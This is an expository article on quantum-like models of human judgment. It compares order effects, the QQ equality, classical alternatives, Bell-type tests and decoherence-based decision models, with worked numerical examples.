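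This connection is general because any two projections, however many dimensions they have, split into separate blocks of one or two dimensions (Jordan's lemma). A degenerate model of two yes-no questions therefore gives the same probabilities as a mixture of simple respondents with differently tilted questions. Researchers cannot tell from data on two questions whether the extra dimensions represent complexity in each person's thinking or differences between people.

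### Why a repeated question is a problem

Suppose someone says that Clinton is honest, answers a question about Gore, and is then asked about Clinton again. The person will presumably say yes again. In the invented example, though, the chance of a second yes is only even, because answering the Gore question moves the person's state to 45 degrees from the Clinton directions.

Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, prove that this conflict does not depend on the choice of angle. Suppose a person says yes to A and then yes to B, which leaves a state proportional to BAψ. The person is certain to say yes to A again only if this state already lies in the "yes" space for A, so that projecting it there has no effect:

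ABAψ = BAψ.

Khrennikov and colleagues also require this to hold for all states close to ψ, since people do not arrive at an interview in one exact state of mind. Projections are linear, so an equation that holds for all nearby states holds for every state, which gives ABA = BA. Taking the adjoint reverses the order of a product of projections, so ABA = AB. Together, the equations give AB = BA, so the questions commute and there is no order effect.

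A positive-operator-valued measure (POVM) is a more general kind of quantum measurement that allows noisy answers, which may change even when the same question is repeated immediately. Khrennikov and colleagues show that, in the form they consider, a POVM that guarantees the same answer on immediate repetition must consist of ordinary projections, so the proof above still applies.

The proof applies only to questions that people answer the same way when asked again. As an exception, Khrennikov and colleagues describe someone who agrees to eat a chocolate bar, then says that they want to lose weight, and so declines the chocolate when asked again. They thought it "almost certain" that people would repeat their answers to questions like the ones about Clinton and Gore, but they knew of no systematic experiment that had tested this.

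### Do people repeat their answers?

Busemeyer, who co-wrote that proof, later tested the assumption with Wang. They recruited 325 people online and used 12 pairs of issues that had produced order effects in earlier research. Participants rated one issue, such as their approval of President Obama, from 0 to 100, then a second, such as their satisfaction with the country, and then the first again. The researchers also had them memorise two three-digit numbers to discourage them from recalling their first rating.

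The ratings changed noticeably. The standard deviation of each participant's changes across the 12 issues averaged about 10 points. It was below 3.5 points for a quarter of participants and above 15 for another quarter. Busemeyer and Wang conclude that the results support the quantum-like prediction that an incompatible question disturbs an earlier answer.

But moving a slider by 10 points is different from changing yes to no. Busemeyer and Wang's quantum-like model, fitted to earlier rating data, predicts that people will rarely cross the middle of the scale, with a probability of about 10% in the most extreme case they considered. A reversal rate that low fits common sense better than the even chance in the two-dimensional example. It also means that the experiment provides little evidence about whether people reverse yes-no answers.

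The instructions may also have encouraged participants to change their ratings. Before the second rating, participants read a reminder that they had just thought about the other issue, along with the capitalized words "AT THIS MOMENT". They recalled almost all the three-digit numbers correctly, so the memory task may not have prevented them from remembering their earlier ratings.

Busemeyer and Wang did not have participants rate the same issue twice in a row, because doing so would have changed the time between ratings and made recall easier. Without such a condition, the experiment cannot distinguish disturbance by the second issue from ordinary imprecision in using the slider. This condition would have provided the clearest test, because the quantum-like model predicts perfect agreement between immediate repetitions and a classical model with measurement error does not.

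Busemeyer and Wang found that when ratings of the two issues in a pair correlated more weakly, the two ratings of the first issue did too, as their model predicted. Across the 12 pairs, these two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.86. Imprecise ratings could produce the same pattern, because random error in rating an issue weakens that rating's correlation with any other, including a second rating of the same issue. In 10 of the 12 pairs, the second rating of the first issue correlated more strongly with the rating of the other issue than the first rating did. This is better evidence that the question in between had an influence, but it does not show that the influence follows quantum rules.

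### Quantum instruments as a repair

By 2025, Busemeyer had accepted that projections cannot account for people's memory of their own answers. In *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) explain that when two questions are incompatible, answering the second interferes with the record of the previous answer. They propose replacing projections with quantum instruments, which the mathematical physicists Brian Davies and John Lewis introduced to allow more flexible measurements. An instrument can keep the usual Born rule for the probability of each answer while changing the state in some way other than by projection.

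*Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) used quantum instruments to model order effects together with stable repeated answers. A later review, *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling in biology, cognition* (2023), reports that Ozawa and Khrennikov also proved that instruments can satisfy the QQ equality while reproducing both effects.

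This is possible if a person's state has two parts, a belief and a memory with an empty space for each answer. When the person first hears a question, the model projects the belief as before and stores the answer in memory. If the question is repeated, the person gives the stored answer and the belief does not change. In the sequence A, B, A, the first two answers have exactly the same probabilities as in the projection model, so they show the order effect and satisfy the QQ equality. The third answer always matches the first. The earlier proof does not apply because a question's effect on the state now depends on whether its answer is already stored.

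This repair is psychologically sensible, since people remember what they have just said, but it weakens the argument from the surveys. Projections guarantee the QQ equality, whereas instruments in general do not, so a modeller has to choose instruments that preserve it. In the construction above, the equality still comes entirely from the projections, and the stable answers come from an ordinary classical memory. Tull and Ozawa note that classical instruments can also produce order effects, stable repetition and the QQ equality together.

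## Can classical models explain order effects too?

Classical models can easily explain order effects if they allow answering a question to change a person's state of mind. The QQ equality is harder to explain, but some classical models predict it too. A different kind of experiment could in principle rule out a broad class of classical models, though no published result has convincingly done so.

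### Two meanings of "classical"

Critics of classical probability usually have Bayesian models in mind, in which a question measures a person's state without changing it. Suppose a respondent in state s says yes to question A with probability a(s) and to question B with probability b(s). The probability of a yes to both is the average of a(s) × b(s) over all respondents. This product is the same in either order, so a Bayesian model cannot produce an order effect, whatever its probabilities are.

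A classical instrument can also change the state. Tull and Ozawa give an example that involves no chance. A person is in one of two states, "yes" or "no". Answering question A reveals the state without changing it, while answering question B reveals the state and then reverses it. Someone who starts in the "yes" state answers yes to both questions if A comes first, but answers yes to B and then no to A if B comes first.

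This is an extreme order effect without superposition or interference between amplitudes. But it violates the QQ equality, because the person gives the same answer to both questions in one order and different answers in the other. Order effects can therefore arise when answers change the state, but this does not by itself explain why the effects cancel as they do in opinion polls.

### A classical model for any sequence of answers

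Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical Markov model can reproduce essentially any data from sequences of decisions. In their model, the state is a record of the questions a person has answered and the answers they gave. The chance of each next answer is the share of people with the same record who gave that answer. Multiplying these chances along a sequence reproduces the observed frequencies.

The proof assumes a finite set of possible answers and no-signalling from the future, which means that answers to earlier questions do not depend on which questions come later. A poll that asks two questions in both orders automatically meets the second condition, because the same question always follows each opening question. In longer experiments, this condition could fail if participants knew which questions were coming and adjusted their early answers.

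In the face experiment, participants attacked 69% of narrow faces when they only decided whether to attack, but 59% when they classified the face first. Three states are enough to model the experiment: "start", "yes" and "no". "Yes" means "good guy" after the classification and "attack" after the decision. The table gives the probability of "yes" at each step.

| State before the question | Chance of classifying as "good" | Chance of attacking |
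|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Yes ("good") | any value | 0.41 |
| No ("bad") | any value | 0.63 |

A participant who only decides goes straight from "start" to "attack" with probability 0.69. One who classifies first attacks with probability 0.17 × 0.41 + 0.83 × 0.63 = 0.59. The two "any value" entries don't matter because nobody in the experiment classified a face twice.

Nothing in the model connects the 0.69 to the other entries, so it could have fitted any other rate equally well. The three-state model of the Clinton–Gore poll has the same problem. The shares of the four possible answer pairs add up to one in each question order, so the two orders give six independent numbers, and the model needs six probabilities to reproduce them. Tull and Ozawa accept that such models essentially store the data and may be unsatisfactory as explanations.

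The theorem refutes the claim that order effects are impossible in classical probability. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) examines the harder question of whether classical probability can explain them without contrived models.

### Respondents who copy or contradict themselves

One classical model predicts the QQ equality. Ozawa and Khrennikov published it in 2021 as a set of quantum instruments without coherence, and Tull and Ozawa point out that it is equivalent to a deterministic classical model. Each respondent starts with an opinion on both questions and follows one of three rules. Independent respondents answer both questions with their own opinions. Copiers change their second opinion to match their first answer, and contrarians change it to the opposite of their first answer.

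The QQ equality follows because the order of the questions does not affect whether a person gives the same answer to both. Copiers always do, contrarians never do, and independent respondents do only if their two opinions already match. The equality therefore holds for any mix of people, provided that each person follows the same rule in both orders. If the interviewer repeats the first question at the end, everyone gives the same answer as before, which the projection model cannot guarantee.

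The following mix reproduces every percentage in the Clinton–Gore poll to within 0.2 points.

| Respondents | Share | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, trust both | 48.9% | yes to both | yes to both |
| Independent, trust neither | 21.4% | no to both | no to both |
| Independent, trust only Gore | 17.7% | yes only to Gore | yes only to Gore |
| Independent, trust only Clinton | 2.5% | yes only to Clinton | yes only to Clinton |
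| Copiers, trust only Gore | 7.4% | no to both | yes to both |
| Contrarians, trust both | 2.1% | yes only to Clinton | yes only to Gore |

Fewer than a tenth of respondents need to be sensitive to order for the model to fit the poll. The share of each type of respondent comes from the same poll, so the close fit is not a test of the model. Other mixes of respondents would fit equally well, because the poll data do not identify which individuals would have changed their answers.

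### Repeat-choice models

Wang and colleagues challenged researchers to find a classical explanation of the QQ equality. In *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments* (2018), Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder responded with a class of repeat-choice models. Some of these models predict the equality without adjustable parameters, and others make it very likely. The models describe the survey data about as well as the quantum-like model does.

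The simplest version of the idea needs only one parameter. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise gives an honest opinion. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

r + (1 − r) × (chance that the two honest opinions match),

which is the same in either order. The equality is derived here, because it holds for every value of r. If people repeat a yes more readily than a no, it generally fails, so a more flexible version of the model permits the equality without predicting it.

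This simple version cannot explain every poll. If all respondents are equally likely to repeat their first answer, each politician's approval rating moves towards the other's when that politician comes second. This happened with Clinton and Gore, but the gap between Gingrich and Dole widened. In the poll on racial hostility, more people agreed with each statement when it came second, which the simple version cannot produce either. A model in which people repeat a yes more readily than a no can produce that rise, but it no longer guarantees the equality. A mix of copiers and contrarians can produce both patterns and keep the equality, but the modeller has to choose the mix separately for each poll.

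Kellen and colleagues also warn against testing models on pooled data as if all respondents were alike. This can lead researchers to reject some repeat-choice models even when they are true of every individual. The quantum-like model does not necessarily have this problem, since averaging over different people preserves the QQ equality.

### Anchoring and carry-over

Another familiar explanation in survey research is anchoring, in which the first answer pulls the second towards it. Wang and colleagues examined an anchoring model and a repeat-choice model. They argued that each satisfies the equality only under narrow constraints, and that these constraints could also prevent the model from producing order effects.

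A small example shows that the constraints need not do so. Suppose someone would say yes to A with probability 0.5 and to B with probability 0.7 if asked only that question. A yes to the first question raises the chance of a yes to the second by 0.1, and a no lowers it by 0.1. If A comes first, the chance of matching answers is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. If B comes first, it is also 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.60. But the chance of two yeses depends on the order. It is 0.40 with A first and 0.42 with B first.

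If answering "no" did not affect the next answer, the chances of matching answers would be 0.55 and 0.57, so the equality would fail. Anchoring in general is therefore compatible with the equality but does not predict it. A satisfactory account has to explain why "yes" and "no" should have equally strong effects on the next answer.

### Noise and priming

Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, try to derive the equality from a theory of how people estimate probabilities. On this theory, someone judging how likely A is draws a sample of memories and counts those that are instances of A, but misreads each memory with a small probability d. The average estimate is then

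(1 − 2d) × P(A) + d,

which lies closer to one half than the true probability. With d = 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 produces an average estimate of 0.82.

To explain order effects, Costello and Watts add priming to their model. Memories that someone has just counted as instances of B are more likely to appear in the next sample. If A and B tend to go together, this raises the estimate for A by an amount c, proportional to the strength of their association. "Not A" and "not B" are associated to exactly the same degree, so counting instances of "not B" raises the estimate for "not A" by the same c. This symmetry could explain why answering yes or no to the first question has an equally large effect on the second answer, and Costello and Watts derive the QQ equality from it.

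But their derivation needs an assumption that their formulas leave out. In the example above, with c = 0.1, the formulas give yes and no to A after question B a probability of 0.6 each, which is impossible. The derivation works if a yes to B primes instances of B and a no primes everything else. The model then becomes the anchoring model with equal pulls, and the overall probability of a yes to A after question B is 0.54 instead of 0.60.

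Costello and Watts also predict the direction of order effects. Asking question B first should make yes answers to question A more common if people who say yes to B are more likely than others to say yes to A, and less common if they are less likely. Across the 72 surveys and experiments, their measure of this association had a correlation of 0.41 with the order effects, rising to 0.71 among the 17 with the largest effects.

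This is an advantage over the quantum-like model, which has to estimate the direction from the order effect itself. But the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because both correlated quantities are calculated using the same answers to the second question. The tested formula also assumes that priming does not depend on the first answer, whereas the QQ equality requires that it does.

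The theory also explains regularities in probability estimates that are unrelated to question order. People's estimates for A and for B have about the same sum as their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B", as probability theory requires. The average discrepancy ranged from −0.07 to 0.03 in four data sets. But the sum of the estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" exceeded the estimate for A by 0.25 to 0.38 on average. The theory predicts both results because noise adds one extra d to each estimate. The d's cancel in the first comparison, which has two estimates on each side, but not in the second, which has two on one side and one on the other.

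Costello and Watts show that the basic quantum-like model cannot produce this combination. Its defenders could restrict the model to choices, or add a step that pushes estimates towards one half. Costello and Watts object that the restriction would mean abandoning the model's existing applications to estimates, and that the added step has no independent justification.

The noise theory also has difficulties. Yearsley and Trueblood (2017) found that people sometimes gave a higher average estimate for "A and B" than for A alone even when the estimate for "A and B" was above 0.5, which noise alone should not produce. Costello and Watts suggest that order effects lowered the estimates for A.

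### Labelling answers by context

Dzhafarov and Kon argue that order effects never conflicted with classical probability. In their view, a random variable is identified by both what the researcher measures and the circumstances of the measurement. "The answer about Clinton when his question comes first" and "the answer about Clinton after the Gore question" are therefore two different variables. No rule of probability requires them to have the same distribution, just as none requires two dice to be equally fair.

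This labelling works for any experiment, so it predicts nothing. It would fit a poll in which trust in Clinton rose from 5% to 95% after the Gore question as easily as it fits the real poll. Dzhafarov and Kon accept this and expect a more specific theory to supply the predictions. They count quantum probability as one such theory. On this view, quantum-like and classical models of order effects compete as psychological theories, and neither replaces classical probability.

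The labels do allow a further analysis. Trust in Clinton was 5.3 points higher when his question came second, and trust in Gore was 9.5 points lower, so at least those shares of people must answer differently in the two orders. Dzhafarov and Kon call a system noncontextual if changes of this minimum size can account for all the data, including how the answers are paired. With two yes-no questions, this requires the share giving matching answers to differ between the orders by no more than the two changes combined, here 14.8 points. The actual difference was 0.3 points, so this system is noncontextual. The same is true whenever the QQ equality holds exactly, because the difference is then zero.

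### Are quantum-like models more constrained?

The best defense of quantum-like models is that a poll violating the QQ equality would have refuted the projection model, whereas the three-state Markov model is compatible with any poll result. The quantum-like prediction also deserves more credit than the classical explanation because Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality before the large survey test, while Kellen and colleagues developed their models in response to it.

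The face experiment shows a similar difference. Tull and Ozawa describe a two-dimensional quantum-like model that fits the data for narrow faces with a phase of about 75 degrees but cannot fit the data for wide faces. A three-state classical model could fit both.

But Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found that the most constrained quantum-like models, which have a single direction for each answer, fail on most surveys. For models with more dimensions, the QQ equality is the only exact prediction that researchers have tested, and it reduces the number of independent values in a two-question poll only from six to five. Models that use general quantum instruments don't necessarily satisfy the equality.

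In *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*, Moreira and Wichert (2017) find that a classical model based on projections gives the same results for order effects as the quantum model, because interference plays no role in the calculation. They recommend the classical model to anyone who only wants predictions, since it makes fewer assumptions, and the quantum model to those who want a more general theory.

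For a pair of questions, a classical model with copiers and contrarians predicts the QQ equality as firmly as projection models do, and it explains repeated answers better. Tull and Ozawa say a projection model would still be compelling if it explained a large data set with very few parameters, even though a classical model would always exist.

### Joint decisions and Bell inequalities

Since sequences of answers cannot rule out every classical model, Tull and Ozawa propose studying joint decisions, in which a person makes two judgments at once. In one experiment they suggest, participants watch a video and answer one question about the sound and one about the image. The sound question is either "Is it loud?" (A) or "Is it far away?" (A′), and the image question is either "Is it red?" (B) or "Is it natural?" (B′). Each participant gets one of the four possible pairs.

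A classical parallel model assumes that the mind represents the sound and the image separately. The two representations can be correlated, but each answer depends only on its own representation and its own question. Suppose first that a participant has a definite answer ready for all four questions. Going round the loop from A to B to A′ to B′ and back to A, the answer must change an even number of times. The number of matching pairs is therefore also even. It follows that the quantity

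match(A, B) + match(A′, B) + match(A′, B′) − match(A, B′),

where a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, is always either 0 or 2. The average over a population must lie between 0 and 2. Adding chance to the answers does not change this, because a random answer is equivalent to a mixture of definite ones.

This is a Bell inequality. Quantum theory allows a total as high as about 2.41, for example if the first three pairs match 85% of the time and the last pair 15%.

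A convincing violation would also have to satisfy a condition called no-signalling, which means that the share of people who call the sound loud must be the same whichever image question accompanies it, and likewise for every other question. If this condition fails, one question might be influencing the answer to the other, and no parallel model, classical or quantum, could fit. To support quantum models in particular, the result should also stay within the quantum limit.

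Even then, the argument depends on the two judgments being separate. Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical Markov model can reproduce any no-signalling data if the second answer may depend on the first question and its answer.

Researchers have reported violations, mostly in studies of how people combine concepts. In one study by Diederik Aerts and colleagues (2018), participants chose the pair of directions that best represented "two different wind directions". The first direction came from either north and south (A) or east and west (A′). The second came from either northeast and southwest (B) or southeast and northwest (B′). If we count a pair as a match when both directions are listed first in their sets or both are listed second, the match rates for the four combinations of sets give 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.24, which is below the classical minimum of 0.

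But the choices also influenced each other. About 38% of participants chose northeast when the other options were north and south, compared with 55% when they were east and west. This is unsurprising, since people were looking for two directions that went well together. Tull and Ozawa report that the other prominent examples they examined, which used phrases such as "the animal acts" and "ring pen", also fail the no-signalling condition.

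Dzhafarov and Kon give a version of the inequality that allows for such influences by widening the limits according to how much each choice changes with its partner. For the wind directions, these changes add up to 0.34, so the lower limit falls from 0 to −0.34. The observed value of −0.24 is above this limit, so direct influence between the choices is enough to account for the apparent violation.

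Aerts has replied that unequal percentages do not prove that a signal passed between the two choices. He and his colleagues treat each pair of choices as a single entangled measurement that does not divide into two. Tull and Ozawa answer that Bell's theorem does not exclude classical models of undivided measurements, and that a classical model can assign each pair its observed probability. They suspect that the many connections within the mind may make it difficult or impossible to find judgments that satisfy no-signalling.

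## What does decoherence do to choice probabilities?

Decoherence can remove the interference term from a quantum-like model and return a choice probability to its classical value. Whether it does depends on when coherence is lost and in which basis. Decoherence does not make incompatible questions compatible, so order effects can remain.

All decoherence shrinks the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix. Dephasing is the simplest case, because it leaves the diagonal probabilities alone.

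### The master equation

Most open-system models of decisions use one equation from physics, named GKSL after Gorini, Kossakowski, Sudarshan and Lindblad:

dρ/dt = −i[H, ρ] + Σₖ (LₖρLₖ† − ½{Lₖ†Lₖ, ρ}).

Here ρ is the density matrix, t is time, dρ/dt is the rate at which ρ changes, and i is the square root of −1. The Hamiltonian H is a table of numbers that determines how a state would change on its own, and [H, ρ] means Hρ − ρH. The first term alone gives Schrödinger's equation for density matrices.

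The remaining terms describe the environment. Each jump operator Lₖ is a table representing one way the environment acts on the state. Lₖ† is the same table with its rows and columns swapped and its complex entries conjugated, {X, Y} means XY + YX, and Σₖ sums over all the jump operators.

The equation always gives valid probabilities. It assumes that the next change depends only on the present state. In *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making*, Asano and Khrennikov accept that this assumption holds only approximately for the brain.

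The state in the two-stage gamble undergoes pure dephasing in the basis "won" and "lost" when H is zero and there are two jump operators. Each operator has a single nonzero entry, √G, which is in the "won" position on the diagonal for one and the "lost" position for the other. The terms LₖρLₖ† add G times the diagonal of ρ to dρ/dt, and the other terms subtract G times the whole of ρ. The diagonal entries therefore stay constant, while each coherence c obeys dc/dt = −Gc and shrinks to exp(−Gt) of its starting value after time t.

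G is the dephasing rate. Published rates need careful reading because the coefficient of a jump operator is not always the rate at which coherence decays. In *Lindblad Quantum Dynamics as Euler-Poincaré Reduction on Adjoint-Coupled Semidirect Products* (2025), for example, an operator with strength γ makes coherence decay at rate 2γ.

### The gamble under dephasing

In Tversky and Shafir's gamble, the classical average was 0.64 and the interference term was −0.28. The interference term is proportional to the coherence between "won" and "lost". If dephasing acts on that coherence for a time t before the person weighs up the gamble, the probability of playing again is

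0.64 − 0.28 exp(−Gt).

| Gt | Coherence left | Probability of playing again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 47% |
| 1 | 37% | 54% |
| 1.72 | 18% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 63% |

Any weighted average of the two known rates lies between 59% and 69%. The formula's result enters this range once Gt exceeds about 1.72, at which point 18% of the coherence remains. A rate inside the classical range is therefore weak evidence that coherence has gone. With 98 participants, as in the original experiment, the standard error is about five points, so researchers could hardly tell 59% from the fully classical 64%.

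Dephasing also gives the modeller another adjustable parameter. An interference angle of 141.8 degrees with no dephasing and an angle of 180 degrees with Gt = 0.24 fit the observed 36% equally well. A single percentage is not enough to distinguish these two cases, or to distinguish a fast dephasing rate acting briefly from a slow one acting for longer.

The formula also has a classical interpretation. *Error matrices in quantum process tomography* (2013), a paper on superconducting circuits, notes that random measurements of a system produce the same equation as random disturbances of its phase. In the gamble, this would mean that people silently settle the question "Did I win?" at random moments, at an average rate of G. By time t, a share exp(−Gt) of them have not yet settled it and play with probability 0.36, while the others play with probability 0.64 on average. Adding the two groups'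 contributions gives exactly the formula above.

A gradual return to 64% would also fit Shafir and Tversky's suggestion that people under uncertainty are slow to think through each possibility, as long as more people do so over time. The return would therefore not show that coherence had been present.

### Which coherence produces the effect?

In *What is Quantum in Probabilistic Explanations of the Sure Thing Principle Violation?*, Farhadi Mahalli and Pusuluk (2023) rewrote Pothos and Busemeyer's belief-action model with density matrices to find the source of its interference. They applied the model to the Prisoner's Dilemma and separated a player's prediction of the opponent's move from the player's own intended action.

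Suppose the prediction and the action start out uncorrelated. The starting state of a player who does not know the opponent's move then splits into three parts:

unknown = p × (known defection) + (1 − p) × (known cooperation) + χ,

where p is the predicted probability of defection. Every entry of χ contains the coherence of the prediction as a factor. The evolution is linear, so the split still holds at any later time. If the prediction starts without coherence, χ is zero and stays zero, and the unknown rate equals the weighted average at every moment. The argument covers open-system evolution as well as Schrödinger's equation.

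Interference requires coherence in the prediction, but coherence alone is not enough. At the start, χ has only off-diagonal entries, which do not affect the probabilities. Coherence can change the choice probabilities only after the evolution turns some of it into diagonal entries.

Farhadi Mahalli and Pusuluk checked this with seven starting states, using the parameters that Pothos and Busemeyer had fitted. The weighted average failed only in the four cases where the prediction had some coherence. Coherence in the intended action alone had no such effect. Entanglement, a quantum correlation between prediction and action, was no guide either. It appeared in some cases where the average held, and was absent from one where the average failed. (They call the weighted average the sure-thing principle, but their calculation tests only the average.)

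They also object to the starting state in Pothos and Busemeyer's model. An even superposition has zero von Neumann entropy, the standard quantum measure of uncertainty, so they consider it unsuitable for an unsure player. They propose halving the coherence, which gives an entropy of 0.81 out of a possible 1. In *A model of adaptive decision making from representation of information environment*, Bagarello, Haven and Khrennikov (2017) hold instead that a superposition contains all the available information about a situation and can still express deep uncertainty about what to do. Zero entropy does not make the state unsuitable, because a player in the superposition would still be equally likely to give either answer about the opponent.

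Halving the coherence would also worsen the fit. If nothing else changed, the fitted gamble model's rate for an unknown result would rise from 37% to 50%. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest cooperation rate the standard models allow with equal weights would fall from 16% to 13%, even further from the observed 37%.

The effect of decoherence depends on when it occurs. Dephasing removes the interference if it acts on the prediction before deliberation. If it acts on the actions after deliberation, the coherence has already contributed to the diagonal probabilities, so the choice rate in the gamble's unknown condition stays at 37%.

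In the belief-action model, dephasing that continues during deliberation will, given enough time, bring everyone's probability of playing to 50%, whether or not they know the result. The Hamiltonian keeps moving amplitude among all four combinations of belief and action, while the environment keeps removing coherence in that basis. The only state that both processes leave unchanged is an even spread over the four combinations. The model would then lose the 69% and 59% rates for known results along with the disjunction effect, so it needs something besides dephasing to settle on a realistic preference.

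### Order effects survive dephasing

Suppose dephasing has removed all coherence from a person's state in the basis of question A, leaving diagonal entries of 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no. Question B's basis is tilted relative to A's, so that someone who has just answered either question gives the same answer to the other with probability 0.7.

| | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | 0.80 | 0.548 |
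| Yes to B | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Yes to both | 0.56 | 0.434 |
| Same answer to both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When A is asked first, the probability of answering yes to B is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, the same as when A is not asked, so the weighted average holds in this direction. When B is asked first, the probability of answering yes to A is 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.548, compared with 0.80 when B is not asked. In Tull and Ozawa's terms, B interferes with A but not the reverse. The probability of answering yes to both also depends on the order, but the QQ equality still holds.

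This happens because coherence depends on the basis. The same state has coherences of about 0.27 when written in the basis of question B. *Shortcomings in the Understanding of Why Cosmological Perturbations Look Classical* (2009) raises the same point as a difficulty for physicists who use decoherence to explain why the early universe looks classical.

Dephasing in both bases would not restore the classical picture, because it would remove the person's opinion along with the order effect. With two dimensions and tilted questions, the only state that is diagonal in both bases gives a probability of 0.5 for every answer. Dephasing in the basis of A, then B, then A again would lower the person's chance of a yes to A from 0.80 to 0.548, and further alternation would bring it closer to 0.5.

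To remove order effects without erasing opinions, the questions themselves have to change. If two questions share a basis and answering is modeled as projection, the projections commute, so their order doesn't matter. A state that is diagonal in the shared basis then behaves like an ordinary probability distribution over opinions people already hold, and answering only reveals them.

For more general instruments, a shared basis is not enough to rule out order effects, because an answer can change the state without creating coherence. This is why the classical respondents who copy or contradict their first answer show order effects. To rule them out, answering must also leave the state undisturbed, apart from revealing information about it.

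*Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory* (2024) states that the interference term is zero for every state if the two questions' instruments commute. Asking A after B cannot change the answer already given to B. Commuting instruments give the same joint probabilities in either order, so asking A first cannot change the overall probabilities of the answers to B either. Dephasing acts on the state and does not make the instruments commute.

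### Decisions as steady states

Khrennikov, Asano and their co-workers give decoherence a larger role, as the process that produces the decision. In their account, which they call decision making through decoherence, the state of mind interacts with its informational environment until it settles into a steady state, one that no longer changes under the GKSL equation. Earlier quantum-like models usually treat an answer as a sudden projection, or "collapse", of the state of mind, but Asano and Khrennikov think that this language mystifies decision-making.

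The state usually takes infinite time to become exactly steady. *Quantum field inspired model of decision making* (2017) points out that a person cannot wait that long, but that physical systems often settle quickly. Asano and Khrennikov likewise assume that people deliberate for about as long as the state takes to relax.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which the steady state is diagonal in the decision basis. The Hamiltonian must itself be diagonal in that basis, which they call the passive case. The environment can act through dephasing, and also through transitions that move probability from one option to another. Finally, every coherence must have a positive damping rate. All the coherences then decay to zero, and the probability pₙ of option n follows

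dpₙ/dt = Σₘ (γₙₘpₘ − γₘₙpₙ),

where γₙₘ is the rate of transitions from option m to option n. This is an ordinary classical Markov process. A second theorem adds that if a chain of transitions leads from every option to every other, the process always ends in the same distribution, wherever it started. Asano and Khrennikov interpret this as open-mindedness, and interpret groups of options that a person cannot leave as dogmatism.

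In the passive case, neither the coherences nor the dephasing rates appear in the equation for pₙ. A person who starts in a superposition therefore has the same choice probabilities at every moment as one who starts in a mixture with the same diagonal. Transitions alone produce the decision, and decoherence removes off-diagonal entries that never affected it. The paper describes this case as equivalent to classical Markov dynamics.

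The transition rates can depend on how much the person values each option. If uₙ is the utility of option n, one choice is

γₘₙ = Γ exp[β(uₘ − uₙ)/2],

where Γ sets the overall speed and β sets how strongly utility affects choice. In the steady state, the flow of probability from n to m equals the flow back, which gives

pₙ = exp(βuₙ) / Σₖ exp(βuₖ).

Economists call this formula the logit rule. Under this rule, people choose better options more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, a person with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time.

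Asano and Khrennikov identify the formula with quantal response equilibrium, a solution concept from game theory. The distribution has the same form, but in an equilibrium each player's utilities must also reflect how likely the other players are to choose each action, and the players' probabilities must be consistent with one another. With fixed utilities, the formula describes one person's noisy response.

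### When coherence never quite disappears

In what Asano and Khrennikov call the active case, the Hamiltonian has off-diagonal entries in the decision basis. These entries keep turning differences in probability into new coherence. Their third theorem shows that if the Hamiltonian connects two options whose steady-state probabilities differ, the steady state cannot be diagonal.

If the steady state were diagonal, damping would contribute nothing, because it is proportional to the coherence. The Hamiltonian would still create coherence between options n and m at a rate proportional to Hₙₘ(pₘ − pₙ), which is not zero. The state would therefore change, so it could not be steady.

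With two options, the remaining coherence has size

|Hₙₘ| × |pₙ − pₘ| / √(D² + (Eₙ − Eₘ)²),

where D is the damping rate of that coherence and Eₙ and Eₘ are the Hamiltonian's diagonal entries. (With more options, different coherences can feed one another, so the formula is not always exact.) Take a connection of strength 1, equal diagonal entries and a probability difference of 0.4. A damping rate of 2 leaves a coherence of 0.2, a rate of 20 leaves 0.02, and a rate of 200 leaves 0.002. Coherence shrinks roughly as one over the damping rate without reaching zero. Strong damping can make it too small to matter in practice.

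Asano and Khrennikov interpret the remaining coherence as continuing deliberation and the Hamiltonian's off-diagonal entries as a sign of personal agency, though they accept that parts of the Hamiltonian could also represent signals from the environment. The remaining coherence does not directly affect the decision, because the density matrix's diagonal alone gives the probability of each option, but it could affect a later question in another basis. The Hamiltonian affects the decision indirectly by shifting these probabilities away from their passive values.

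### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Asano and Khrennikov apply the active case to a Prisoner's Dilemma between Alice and Bob. The decision basis has four outcomes. The Hamiltonian connects mutual cooperation directly with mutual defection, with strength Ω, so a player can move between them in thought without passing through the outcomes in which one player exploits the other. The environment's transitions follow the payoffs and, according to Asano and Khrennikov, pull the players towards mutual defection. The Hamiltonian counteracts that pull, so some mutual cooperation persists in the steady state. How much persists depends on the size of Ω relative to the relaxation rate.

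They write that an active Hamiltonian can reach outcomes "unreachable under purely Markovian classical relaxation". For steady-state probabilities in this game, that is true only if the classical model must keep the same transition rates. Substituting the remaining coherence into the equation for mutual cooperation shows that the Hamiltonian adds a flow of

(2Ω²/D) × (probability of mutual defection − probability of mutual cooperation).

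The steady-state probabilities are exactly the same in a classical Markov model in which players also switch at random between the two outcomes, at a rate of 2Ω²/D in each direction. A stable level of cooperation is therefore not evidence of coherence.

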